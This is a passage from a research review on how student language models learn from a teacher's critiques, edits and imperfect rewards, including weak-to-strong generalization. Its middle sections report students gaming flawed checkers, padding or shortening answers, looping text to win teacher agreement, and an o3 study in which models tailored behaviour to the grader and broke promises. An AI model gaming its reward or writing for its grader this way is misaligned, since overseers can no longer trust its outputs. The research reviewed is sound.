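When the researchers checked 50 of the critiques by hand, they found inaccuracies in about 20 percent. Some of these rejected correct steps, some missed errors and others gave imprecise explanations. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent.

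These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for students that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| The original answers | 35.1 |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o mini | 52.0 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1 |

The student trained on critiques beat the one trained to imitate GPT-4o's answers by almost 7 points. Critiques are longer than ordinary answers, but a student trained on shorter critiques still scored 55.2, so length explains little of the gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that analyzing flawed answers teaches more than imitating good ones.

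They didn't test why the wrong critiques did so little damage, but the cross-entropy calculation suggests one reason. About four in five critiques were accurate, so if the errors were scattered, the accurate critiques would outweigh them in most contexts. The form of the test probably helped too, because a student that learned to reject correct steps in someone else's solution wouldn't necessarily make mistakes in its own.

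Some evidence suggests that the student was a poor critic. When the researchers had it critique and revise its own answers, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it missed errors and flagged correct solutions. GPT-4o's critiques had the same two faults, but weak critics often do, so the similarity doesn't prove that the student inherited them.

The quality of the critiques still mattered. Using the weaker GPT-4o mini as the teacher lowered performance by 5 points, though its critiques may have been less informative as well as less accurate. Lan, Zhang and colleagues are less optimistic. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, they warn that fine-tuning on a single model's flawed critiques passes the errors on to the student. They were training models to write critiques, so a flawed critique was a flawed example of the task itself. The two papers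 are compatible if errors do the most harm when the student has to produce the same kind of text it trained on.

### Why students miss their own errors

Accurate corrections can also fail to teach much. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach small models to notice and fix their own mistakes. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku, where a program can check every step. The researchers inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each error with an admission ("Ah! I made a mistake") and then the correct step. They applied the loss to the admission and the correct step but not to the error, so the students wouldn't learn to make it.

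To test the students, the researchers gave them solutions that stopped right after an error. Some errors were artificial, like those in training, and others were real mistakes by copies of the same models that had trained only on correct solutions. The student based on Qwen2.5 flagged 94 percent of the artificial errors in Sudoku but only 8 percent of the real ones. For Gemma 3 in multiplication, the figures were 83 and 20 percent.

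The student models didn't always fix the errors they recognized. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 78 percent of the real errors but corrected only 40 percent. When students recognized a mistake but failed to fix it, they almost always repeated the same wrong step.

The training raised the accuracy of final answers by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by only about 10 points for two of the three models and not at all for the third.

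The artificial errors were realistic. The researchers collected 100 real multiplication mistakes from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where each mistake occurred. For every model, the artificial errors included exact copies of at least 95 percent of the real ones. The researchers conclude that the difference lies in the context, because a model makes real mistakes at points where it is prone to them, while the artificial errors came at random points.

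This fits the cross-entropy result, in which a student learns what to write in each context separately. An error inserted at random is usually a step the student would have given low probability, so the student may have learned to write that it made a mistake after any low-probability step. But its own mistakes are steps it gave high probability. This explanation would account for both the missed errors and the repeated ones, though the experiment didn't test it.

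Training on a student's real mistakes should work better. In one experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues taught Qwen3-32B to draft a response, review it against the requirements in the prompt, and revise it if the review found a problem. The edits came from the student's own attempts, and GPT-5.4 corrected any review that missed a violation. The student followed the procedure in 92 percent of responses. On prompts with a single requirement of a type it had trained on, it met the requirement 96 percent of the time, up from 85 percent.

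But across all the test prompts, which included many types of requirement that weren't in the training data, the student flagged and revised only 18 percent of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement. Its revisions succeeded 62 percent of the time.

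## What a student learns when fewer corrections earn more reward

Instead of corrected text to imitate, a student trained by reinforcement learning gets a single number for each draft. The simplest version counts the teacher's edits:

reward = −(number of edits)

Some versions base the reward on the size of the edits, such as the number of words changed, instead of the number of corrections. Either way, the student moves toward writing text that its particular teacher leaves unchanged. How close that is to good text depends on which errors the teacher makes.

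### Edits as a cost

The idea of rewarding a model for needing fewer corrections comes from writing assistants, whose users correct the drafts themselves. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, reasoned that people who fix a model's email before sending it are giving feedback without extra work. They scored each draft by the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn it into the user's version. A fixed model inferred the user's preferences from past edits and added a description of them to later prompts, rather than being trained on this score.

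GPT-4 simulated the user in these experiments. When the researchers asked it to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the user's preferences. So they had it first decide whether a draft needed editing. Without this step, no draft could have reached a cost of zero.

*From Model-centered to Human-Centered* (2024) used the number of edits a language model proposes as a measure of a draft's quality. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) examined how to train on edits, with Qwen3 32B as the editor and Llama 3.1 8B as the student. The student can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the original, or use reinforcement learning to reduce the number of edits per token of the draft. They analyzed all three methods mathematically but left reinforcement learning out of their experiments because it was hard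 to implement. Combining imitation with learned preferences reduced the average for summaries from 0.95 to 0.21 edits per token.

Researchers already train image-captioning models by reinforcement learning on another model's list of errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has Gemini 3 Pro compare a student's caption with a reference caption, check each difference against the image and mark the errors. The reward falls with the number and severity of the student's errors. Other evidence comes from training with judges that check the claims in an answer, or with programs that accept or reject a whole answer. All of these rewards rise when the checker finds less wrong with the student's output, although none of them is a count of edits.

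### What one repair is worth

Suppose a student writes a draft of 20 sentences, 4 of them faulty. The teacher flags a faulty sentence with probability 0.8 and a sound one with probability 0.1, and each flag counts as one edit. The expected number of edits is

4 × 0.8 + 16 × 0.1 = 4.8

If the student fixes all four faults, the draft has 20 sound sentences and the expected number falls to

20 × 0.1 = 2.0

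Each repair therefore reduces the number of edits by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average. This difference is Youden's J, the rate at which a test flags real faults minus the rate at which it flags sound cases. J is 1 for a perfect teacher and 0 for a teacher that flags faulty and sound sentences equally often. If J were negative, the student would earn more reward by adding faults.

The two remaining edits are false corrections, but they don't necessarily mislead the student, because they may lower every draft's reward by the same amount. Common reinforcement learning methods have the student write several drafts for the same prompt and compare each draft's reward with the group's average, which cancels any deduction that all the drafts share.

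Researchers who study reinforcement learning describe these errors from the side of the reward, which can be confusing. A missed error is a false positive, because a faulty sentence keeps its reward. A false correction is a false negative, because a sound sentence loses its reward. In these terms,

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

which here is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.7 again.

Random errors make each comparison unreliable. The edit count for the draft with four faults has a standard deviation of about 1.4, twice the average drop in the count from fixing one fault. If the teacher reviews a draft with four faults and another with three, the better draft gets the lower count a little under two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. Over thousands of comparisons, though, the student still earns more reward on average for fixing faults.

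Experiments with much noisier rewards support this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly in mathematics and code, where a checker typically gives each answer a 1 or a 0. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0, which leaves a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5 7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent when all the rewards were correct.

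That result doesn't hold for every model or training setup. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers reversed 30 percent of the rewards, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Another study found that reversing the rewards for 10 percent of individual answers, rather than for whole groups of answers to the same question, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed number of passes through the data and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a student that learned slowly couldn't simply train longer to catch up.

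Missed errors also seem to do more harm than false corrections when J is the same. Gupta and Joshi describe code experiments with a J of 0.3 in which the student scored 14.6 when most of the reward errors were false positives (missed errors) and 16.0 when most were false negatives (false corrections). With correct rewards, it scored 20.8.

In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The evidence that students tolerate random errors is therefore strong for Qwen models doing mathematics but much weaker for other models and for prose.

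### Errors the student can trigger or avoid

The arithmetic changes if the teacher's false corrections all involve one construction. Suppose the student has fixed its faults, and 2 of its 20 sentences contain a hedge such as "usually". The teacher always flags those two sentences and never flags the others. Its false-correction rate is still 10 percent, but the student can now reach zero edits by dropping the hedges.

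The reward favors dropping hedges even while the draft still has faults. Dropping a hedge saves a full edit, compared with 0.8 edits for repairing an unhedged faulty sentence, and is probably easier to learn. Once the faults are gone, the student can increase its reward only by avoiding hedges.

Missed errors can follow a pattern too. Suppose the 20 percent of faults that the teacher misses are all wrong dates and times. The student then earns no reward for correcting a wrong departure time. If it can't repair a muddled sentence, it can write a clear one that gives the wrong time instead. The teacher makes one fewer edit, as if the student had fixed the fault, but the student has only replaced it with one the teacher misses.

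The missed dates and times are an exploitable error, a systematic error that the student can learn to trigger for reward. The flagged hedges are also a systematic error, but one the student can learn to avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding deliberate errors to a checker that was otherwise always right. The task was arithmetic with three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B, for up to 500 steps, then measured their true accuracy on new problems.

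| Error added to the checker | Qwen3 accuracy | OLMo3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that don't use that format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
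| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did the most damage, though how much depended heavily on the word. Students rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like a computer program and then give an arbitrary number as its result, while those rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly solved the problem correctly.

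Even so, the "Certainly" students stopped improving early. Once nearly every answer contains the word, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the student has nothing left to learn from. The Qwen student could still do the arithmetic, but it hadn't become reliable. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it found the right answer at least once for 90 percent of them, compared with 91 percent for the student trained with a correct checker.

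### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure they call conditional advantage. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group of answers to the same problem, divided by the group's standard deviation. To find the conditional advantage of a phrase, the researchers calculate what each answer's advantage would be under a perfect checker, then average this over the answers that contain the phrase:

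C(t) = (1 ÷ |Sₜ|) × Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in Sₜ

Here Sₜ is the set of answers containing the phrase t, and A*(y) is the advantage of answer y under the perfect checker. A positive value means answers with the phrase are right more often than other answers to the same problems.

The researchers then trained about 60 copies of OLMo3, each with a checker that wrongly accepted a different three-word phrase. These four show the main outcomes:

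| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"To the result" comes up naturally when a student adds a number to a running total, so rewarding it also encouraged a sound method. That student's accuracy rose and then leveled off. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the student rewarded for it learned to repeat the prompt over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was less common. That student learned to answer correctly before it learned to use the phrase, and it stopped using the phrase.

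A similar calculation could help with a teacher that corrects prose. If the teacher misses more errors in confidently worded drafts, the student will probably learn to sound confident. The student's accuracy would then stall or fall, depending on whether its confident drafts were initially more or less accurate than its others.

The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the students. In one test, the researchers limited the rule that accepted nearly correct answers to those on one side of the right value, either too high or too low. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but its students ended up worse, especially OLMo3. The researchers suggest that it trained the students to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

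A student also has to find an error before it can exploit it. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during the experiment, so that error didn't harm it. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the base models didn't exploit it either. When it did so 80 percent of the time, the error slowed them considerably but no longer caused a complete collapse. Accepting any answer of a certain length usually caused only a delay, because length is hard to control precisely. The exception was a length of around 300 tokens, which correct answers tended to reach anyway.

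Students can find errors in real judges too. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that tended to accept answers containing a phrase that sounded like the start of careful reasoning. After training against this judge, the student produced just "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in model judges. Students exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to find biases less connected to the task.

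### Right answers in a different style

Wrongly rejecting answers did much less damage than wrongly accepting them. Failing to reward a right answer slows the student's learning but doesn't reinforce wrong answers. In the most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, so the students earned almost no reward at first. Qwen3 switched to Chinese, and OLMo3 added repetitive English words that caused the language-identification program to misclassify its answers. Both then learned to do the arithmetic.

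The milder formatting errors gave a similar result for Qwen3, which finished within half a point of its normal accuracy whether the checker rejected the equation format or required it. OLMo3 did almost as well when the checker rejected the format but finished nearly nine points lower when the checker required it, so false negatives can do more than cause a delay.

Accuracy recovered because the students could write the same right answers in another form, but their writing had changed, and nothing in the reward would change it back. A test that checks only the final number can't show that a student has stopped using English.

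A teacher's false corrections could affect prose in the same way. If a teacher flags every "usually", or a grammatical feature of African American English, a student can learn to avoid it while also making fewer real errors. Its scores for grammar and factual accuracy would look normal, but it would have stopped using a useful word or dialect feature. Wording is incidental to an arithmetic task, but it is part of what the student is supposed to learn in writing.

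But an edit count is probably less dangerous than these collapses suggest. In these experiments, a student could earn the whole reward with a single word, so it no longer needed to be right. In the 20-sentence draft, dropping the hedges would save two edits, but the four faults would still draw 3.2 edits on average, so the student would earn more by fixing them. A collapse would require something that stops the teacher from editing the whole draft, such as a switch to a language the teacher corrects badly.

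The researchers repeated the main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 and saw the same pattern, but all their tests used one arithmetic task and rules they had written themselves. Using a correct checker for some training steps reduced the damage. The effects of combining two errors were hard to predict. Rejecting English while rewarding "Certainly" caused only a delay for Qwen3, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing the English word, while OLMo3 collapsed completely.

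### Shorter drafts and safer sentences

An edit count also depends on how much the student writes. Developers can count the edits in the whole draft or divide by its length, and either choice gives the student a way to earn more without fixing anything. With the same teacher as before:

| Draft | Expected edits | Edits per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences, 4 faulty | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| 20 sentences, none faulty | 2.0 | 0.10 |
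| 5 sentences, 1 faulty | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| The first draft plus 28 sentences that the teacher never flags | 4.8 | 0.10 |

If the reward depends on edits per draft, the student earns more by cutting the text to five sentences than by fixing every fault. If it depends on edits per sentence, adding 28 safe sentences earns as much as fixing every fault. Those sentences could be true, grammatical and pointless, much like the padding that human writers added to raise their e-rater scores.

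In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that answers became shorter under a similar reward. A model judge split each long answer into separate claims, and the answer earned the main reward only if the judge found support for every claim. Longer answers have more chances to fail this test. The researchers expected this problem and penalized uninformative answers, but the penalty did not stop the answers from getting shorter.

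When answering questions about a supplied document, MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, went from 14.2 claims per answer to 6.2. The share of supported claims rose from 85 to 95 percent, but these figures imply that the average answer lost about six supported claims along with about two unsupported ones. On another test, where the student had no document, Qwen3 4B went from 16.6 claims per answer to 5.2, partly because it refused to answer about 30 percent of the questions.

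A student also learns to say less sooner than it learns to get more right. On short trivia questions, MiMo's rate of wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 steps of training, while its rate of right answers barely rose until later. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the student for making as many claims as it had before training, its answers got longer but were less accurate than with the other rewards they tried.

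Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025) rewarded the share of claims that were supported, which is closer to counting edits per sentence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, using web searches to check its claims. The share of supported claims rose from 45.0 to 69.7 percent, and their number per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. But another model that compared answers from before and after training chose the later ones only 43.5 percent of the time.

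Some of the added facts were true but had little to do with the question. Adding a bonus for each supported claim made this worse. The number of supported claims rose to 38.3 and their share to 74.5 percent, but the preference for the new answers fell to 36.9 percent. When asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes in an early experiment, a student model identified him in one sentence, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

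The reward formula may also have helped make the answers longer, though the researchers don't discuss this. To avoid dividing by zero, they divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. An answer with one claim, fully supported, therefore earns 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, earns 0.9.

*ClaimDiff-RL* shows in its caption experiments that rewards based on a detailed list of errors can be better than a single overall score. When Gemini 3 Pro rated each caption from 0 to 10, the captions quickly became shorter, with fewer invented details but more omissions. Captions stayed longer when the reward used the list of errors, probably because the judge could count an important omission as an error. An edit count has the same advantage if the teacher also adds missing information.

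Some model judges accept even empty answers, so a short or vague caption might still give the judge nothing to mark. *ClaimDiff-RL* therefore gives a neutral reward, not the maximum, when the judge finds no differences from the reference caption.

The method also lowers the reward for captions that often use phrases such as "possibly" or "might be", because a student can avoid errors by making no definite claims. But above a certain number, these phrases lower the reward whether or not the doubt is justified, which could teach the student to sound more certain than it should.

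### Agreement through repetition

In on-policy distillation, the teacher rates the tokens of the student's draft without writing any edits. The reward for a token is

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

which is negative when the teacher finds the token less likely than the student did. As with an edit count, the student does better when the teacher has less to object to. But the teacher's probabilities depend on the text so far, which the student wrote.

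Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found that the share of students' answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8 percent to 48.4 percent after they were trained this way on mathematics problems. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times in a single answer.

The repetition brought the teacher's predictions closer to the student's. The researchers took loops that students had written, varied the number of repeats, and measured the difference between the two models' predictions for the next tokens. After 16 repeats, the difference was 63 times smaller, since the most likely continuation of 16 identical sentences is another copy. When the teacher continued a loop, it repeated the same text in 93 percent of cases.

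The experiments with faulty mathematics solutions showed that a student's mistakes can make a teacher more likely to give the same wrong answer. Repetition is a more extreme case. The teacher starts to predict the repeated text even though it is obviously useless, so the training signal almost disappears when the student most needs correction.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether agreement between the student and the teacher indicates useful training material. They trained a small Qwen3 model only on the 60 percent of positions where it and the teacher agreed most, and its accuracy rose from 6.9 to 7.2 percent. Training only on the 20 percent of positions where they disagreed most raised accuracy to 14.6 percent.

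Repetition alone doesn't prove that a student is exploiting its reward. Misra and colleagues found that some of their students repeated text until they reached the length limit, even though those students learned from pairs of original and edited drafts, without a teacher scoring each token. Yu and colleagues have stronger evidence of exploitation. They showed that loops became more common during training and that the teacher made fewer corrections with each repeat, but they describe the link between the two as a conjecture.

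Song and Zheng describe another weakness of penalizing a token, which is that it makes the token less likely without identifying a better one. The alternatives gain probability in proportion to how likely the student already was to write them, so a good word that the student almost never uses gains almost nothing. Rewarding fewer edits probably has a similar effect. If a student loses reward for a clumsy hedge, it may switch to whatever it already writes most often, which could be no hedge at all.

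### Writing for the grader

All of these effects can arise by trial and error, when training reinforces something the student happened to write. A more capable student might instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what users want, a model that writes for its grader behaves just like one that follows its users' wishes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

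The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the two copies then wrote code differently, in line with what each had learned about the grader, the difference had to come from the documents. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might have recognized such a prompt as a test.

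The preferences concerned three features of code: compact list expressions instead of loops, double instead of single quotation marks, and extra checks for unexpected input. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model followed the grader's preferences more often, though the size of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's choices changed much less during training.

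The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had made a supervisor a promise that it could keep only by leaving a coding task unfinished. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 percent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

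Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that others had trained to pass tests by cheating. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

These graders scored code and behavior instead of correcting drafts, and the o3 results come from a single training run, so the effect could differ in size for a student trained on edit counts. But the preferences in the coding tests were ordinary stylistic ones, and the models acted on them without having been rewarded for it. A student that behaved this way could adopt a preference it wrongly attributed to its teacher, so measuring the teacher's actual errors would not be enough to predict what the student learns.

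## When a student inherits its teacher's errors and when it outgrows them

The cross-entropy loss treats a teacher's right and wrong words alike, so a student that perfectly fits its training text repeats the teacher's mistakes. But some students become more accurate than their teachers. This happens when the teacher's mistakes are hard for the student to reproduce, which we can't tell from the teacher's error rate.

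### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model in place of a human supervisor to study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves.

They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. A larger model then trained on those labels without seeing the correct answers. To find out how well the larger model could have done, the researchers trained a second copy of it on correct answers. They then calculated how much of the gap the student had closed:

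share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (copy trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the copy 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40 percent when the teacher was close to them in size, but almost nothing when it was one of the smallest. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent. That task is the closest of the three to judging writing, so the language results may overstate how likely a student is to outgrow its teacher's taste in prose.

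The students copied some of the teacher's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the teacher's errors.

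But larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues also added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer errors.

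### The same accuracy with different errors

Burns and colleagues suspected that whether a student inherits its teacher's errors depends on how easily it can reproduce them, so they built artificial teachers. They had a mid-sized model turn each question in a science quiz into a long list of numbers. Each teacher was a simple classifier that could use only the first part of the list. The student was the same kind of classifier but could use that part and more, so it could reproduce any of the teacher's decisions, right or wrong.

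When the student trained on this teacher's labels, it did little better than the teacher. The researchers then made new labels by flipping correct answers at random until the accuracy matched the teacher's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. Finally, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used the first 300 numbers. The student's accuracy came close to that of the teacher before the flips, because training had filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

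The reason is the same as with the teacher that confused "me" and "I". If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the right labels outnumber the wrong ones among both long and short texts, and the student can reach 100 percent accuracy. If the errors all fall on the longest fifth of the texts, a student that can recognize a long text learns the wrong answers for those texts and can reach only 80 percent.

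In a version of this test on the language questions, the labels of the longest prompts were flipped, and the students began to fit these errors much sooner than the errors of a real small model. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence giving the teacher's answer, which made it trivial to copy. The students recovered an average of 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with around 20 percent without that sentence.

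These results led Burns and colleagues to warn that their main findings could be too optimistic. Their students had not trained on text by small models, so they had trouble predicting a small model's mistakes. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. A larger model might then copy its human supervisors more closely than a smaller one would. The same could happen with a teacher model if the student has already read a lot of text by similar models, although the researchers didn't test that.

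### Errors a student can't fit

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out conditions under which a student corrects its teacher. Their example is a crude teacher that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal.

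A student that treats a review only as a collection of words can copy this rule exactly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. A different student was trained on top of SentenceBERT, a model that assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For this student, the numbers for a review complaining of "an incredible waste of talent" are close to those for other negative reviews, so it can't easily copy the teacher's mistake on that review without also mislabeling similar reviews that the teacher got right.

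The theory has two main conditions. The wrongly labeled examples need plenty of correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases, and the student must usually give neighbors the same label. Let α be the teacher's error rate, and let c measure how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the wrongly labeled ones. If c is 0.8, for instance, a group containing half of the correctly labeled examples has neighbors among at least 40 percent of the wrongly labeled ones. For a student that always treats neighbors alike and follows the teacher closely enough,

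student's error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c)

This guarantees that the student improves on the teacher only if the two disagree less than 1.5cα of the time. The student has to follow the teacher closely overall without fitting its mistakes.

In the experiment, the same student made fewer errors than its teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones. On negative reviews, the teacher's error rate was 11 percent, and the student's was 4 percent in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, the teacher's error rate was 33 percent and the student's was 35 percent. The estimate of c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones.

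Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simpler result for students that learn to give numerical scores:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The student's and teacher's errors are the average squared differences between their scores and the true ones. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's scores after training and the teacher's. The student's error is guaranteed to be lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

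The proof assumes that the student can learn the true scoring function, and that training finds the function closest to the teacher's among those the student can learn. The average of any two of those functions must also be one the student can learn, which is the case when training adjusts only a model's last layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to cross-entropy. When the averaging condition fails, its version combines several student models and adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

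Suppose a teacher scores essays by their quality, plus a bonus for length, plus unpredictable variation. The bonus contributes 0.16 to the teacher's average squared error and the variation contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.41. A student that can recognize both quality and length will learn the bonus but not the variation. Its misfit, measured against the teacher's scores, is 0.25, and its error, measured against true quality, is 0.16. The student is much more accurate than its teacher, but all of its remaining error comes from the length bonus.

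These studies used labels and scores, but the reasoning also applies to corrections. If a teacher habitually replaces "but" with "however", the student will probably inherit the habit. The rule is easy to fit because the student only has to recognize one word and can follow the rule without getting anything else wrong. The student's knowledge of English also does little to prevent this, since both words are acceptable.

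Suppose the teacher sometimes deletes a necessary "not" because it has lost track of a long argument. A student that follows the argument will have trouble predicting these deletions, since the teacher keeps the word in many similar passages. The student may therefore learn the teacher's valid corrections without this mistake. Errors tied to length, formality or dialect are probably more like the "however" habit, because language models recognize those features easily.

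A student can outgrow its teacher's errors only if it is able to learn the right answers, and a small student corrected by a large teacher often isn't. It may be unable to learn either the teacher's mistakes or the right answers, in which case its disagreement with the teacher reflects its own weakness and doesn't guarantee improvement.

### Teachers and students with the same blind spots

If a student outgrows its teacher by drawing on its own knowledge, it should gain less from a teacher that makes the same mistakes it does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this by measuring how similar the teacher and student were before training. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. So the researchers subtracted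 the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues repeated the OpenAI experiment on 15 language tasks, with four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion. The students averaged 75.1 percent accuracy before training and 82.5 percent after, compared with 79.2 percent for the teachers. Students gained less from teachers that were more similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

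They also compared each student with a copy trained on correct answers. On questions where the copy was right and the teacher was wrong, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time, so it was relying on its own knowledge. On questions where the teacher was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge it gained from the teacher. A teacher with different strengths can therefore supply knowledge the student lacks.

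Similarity also affects how models judge each other's answers. In one experiment, nine models marked answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Controlling for the judged models' real accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A student trained on such a judge's scores would lose little reward for mistakes that the judge also makes.

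Using a teacher from another company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, models from three companies shifted students' essays in much the same direction. Goel and colleagues' results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity itself reduces what a student gains. They also measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't show how well the measure would work for prose.

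### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

A teacher's preference can also reach a student through unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by telling a teacher model that it loved owls and having it write lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that after training on the lists, a copy of the same model chose the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

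Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting point. If two models begin with the same weights, training one on the other's output tends to make it more like the other overall, even on subjects the output doesn't mention.

Gisler and colleagues' own experiment is closer to correction. They gave GPT-4.1 nano 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, told it that it loved a certain animal, and asked for faithful paraphrases. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved an animal.

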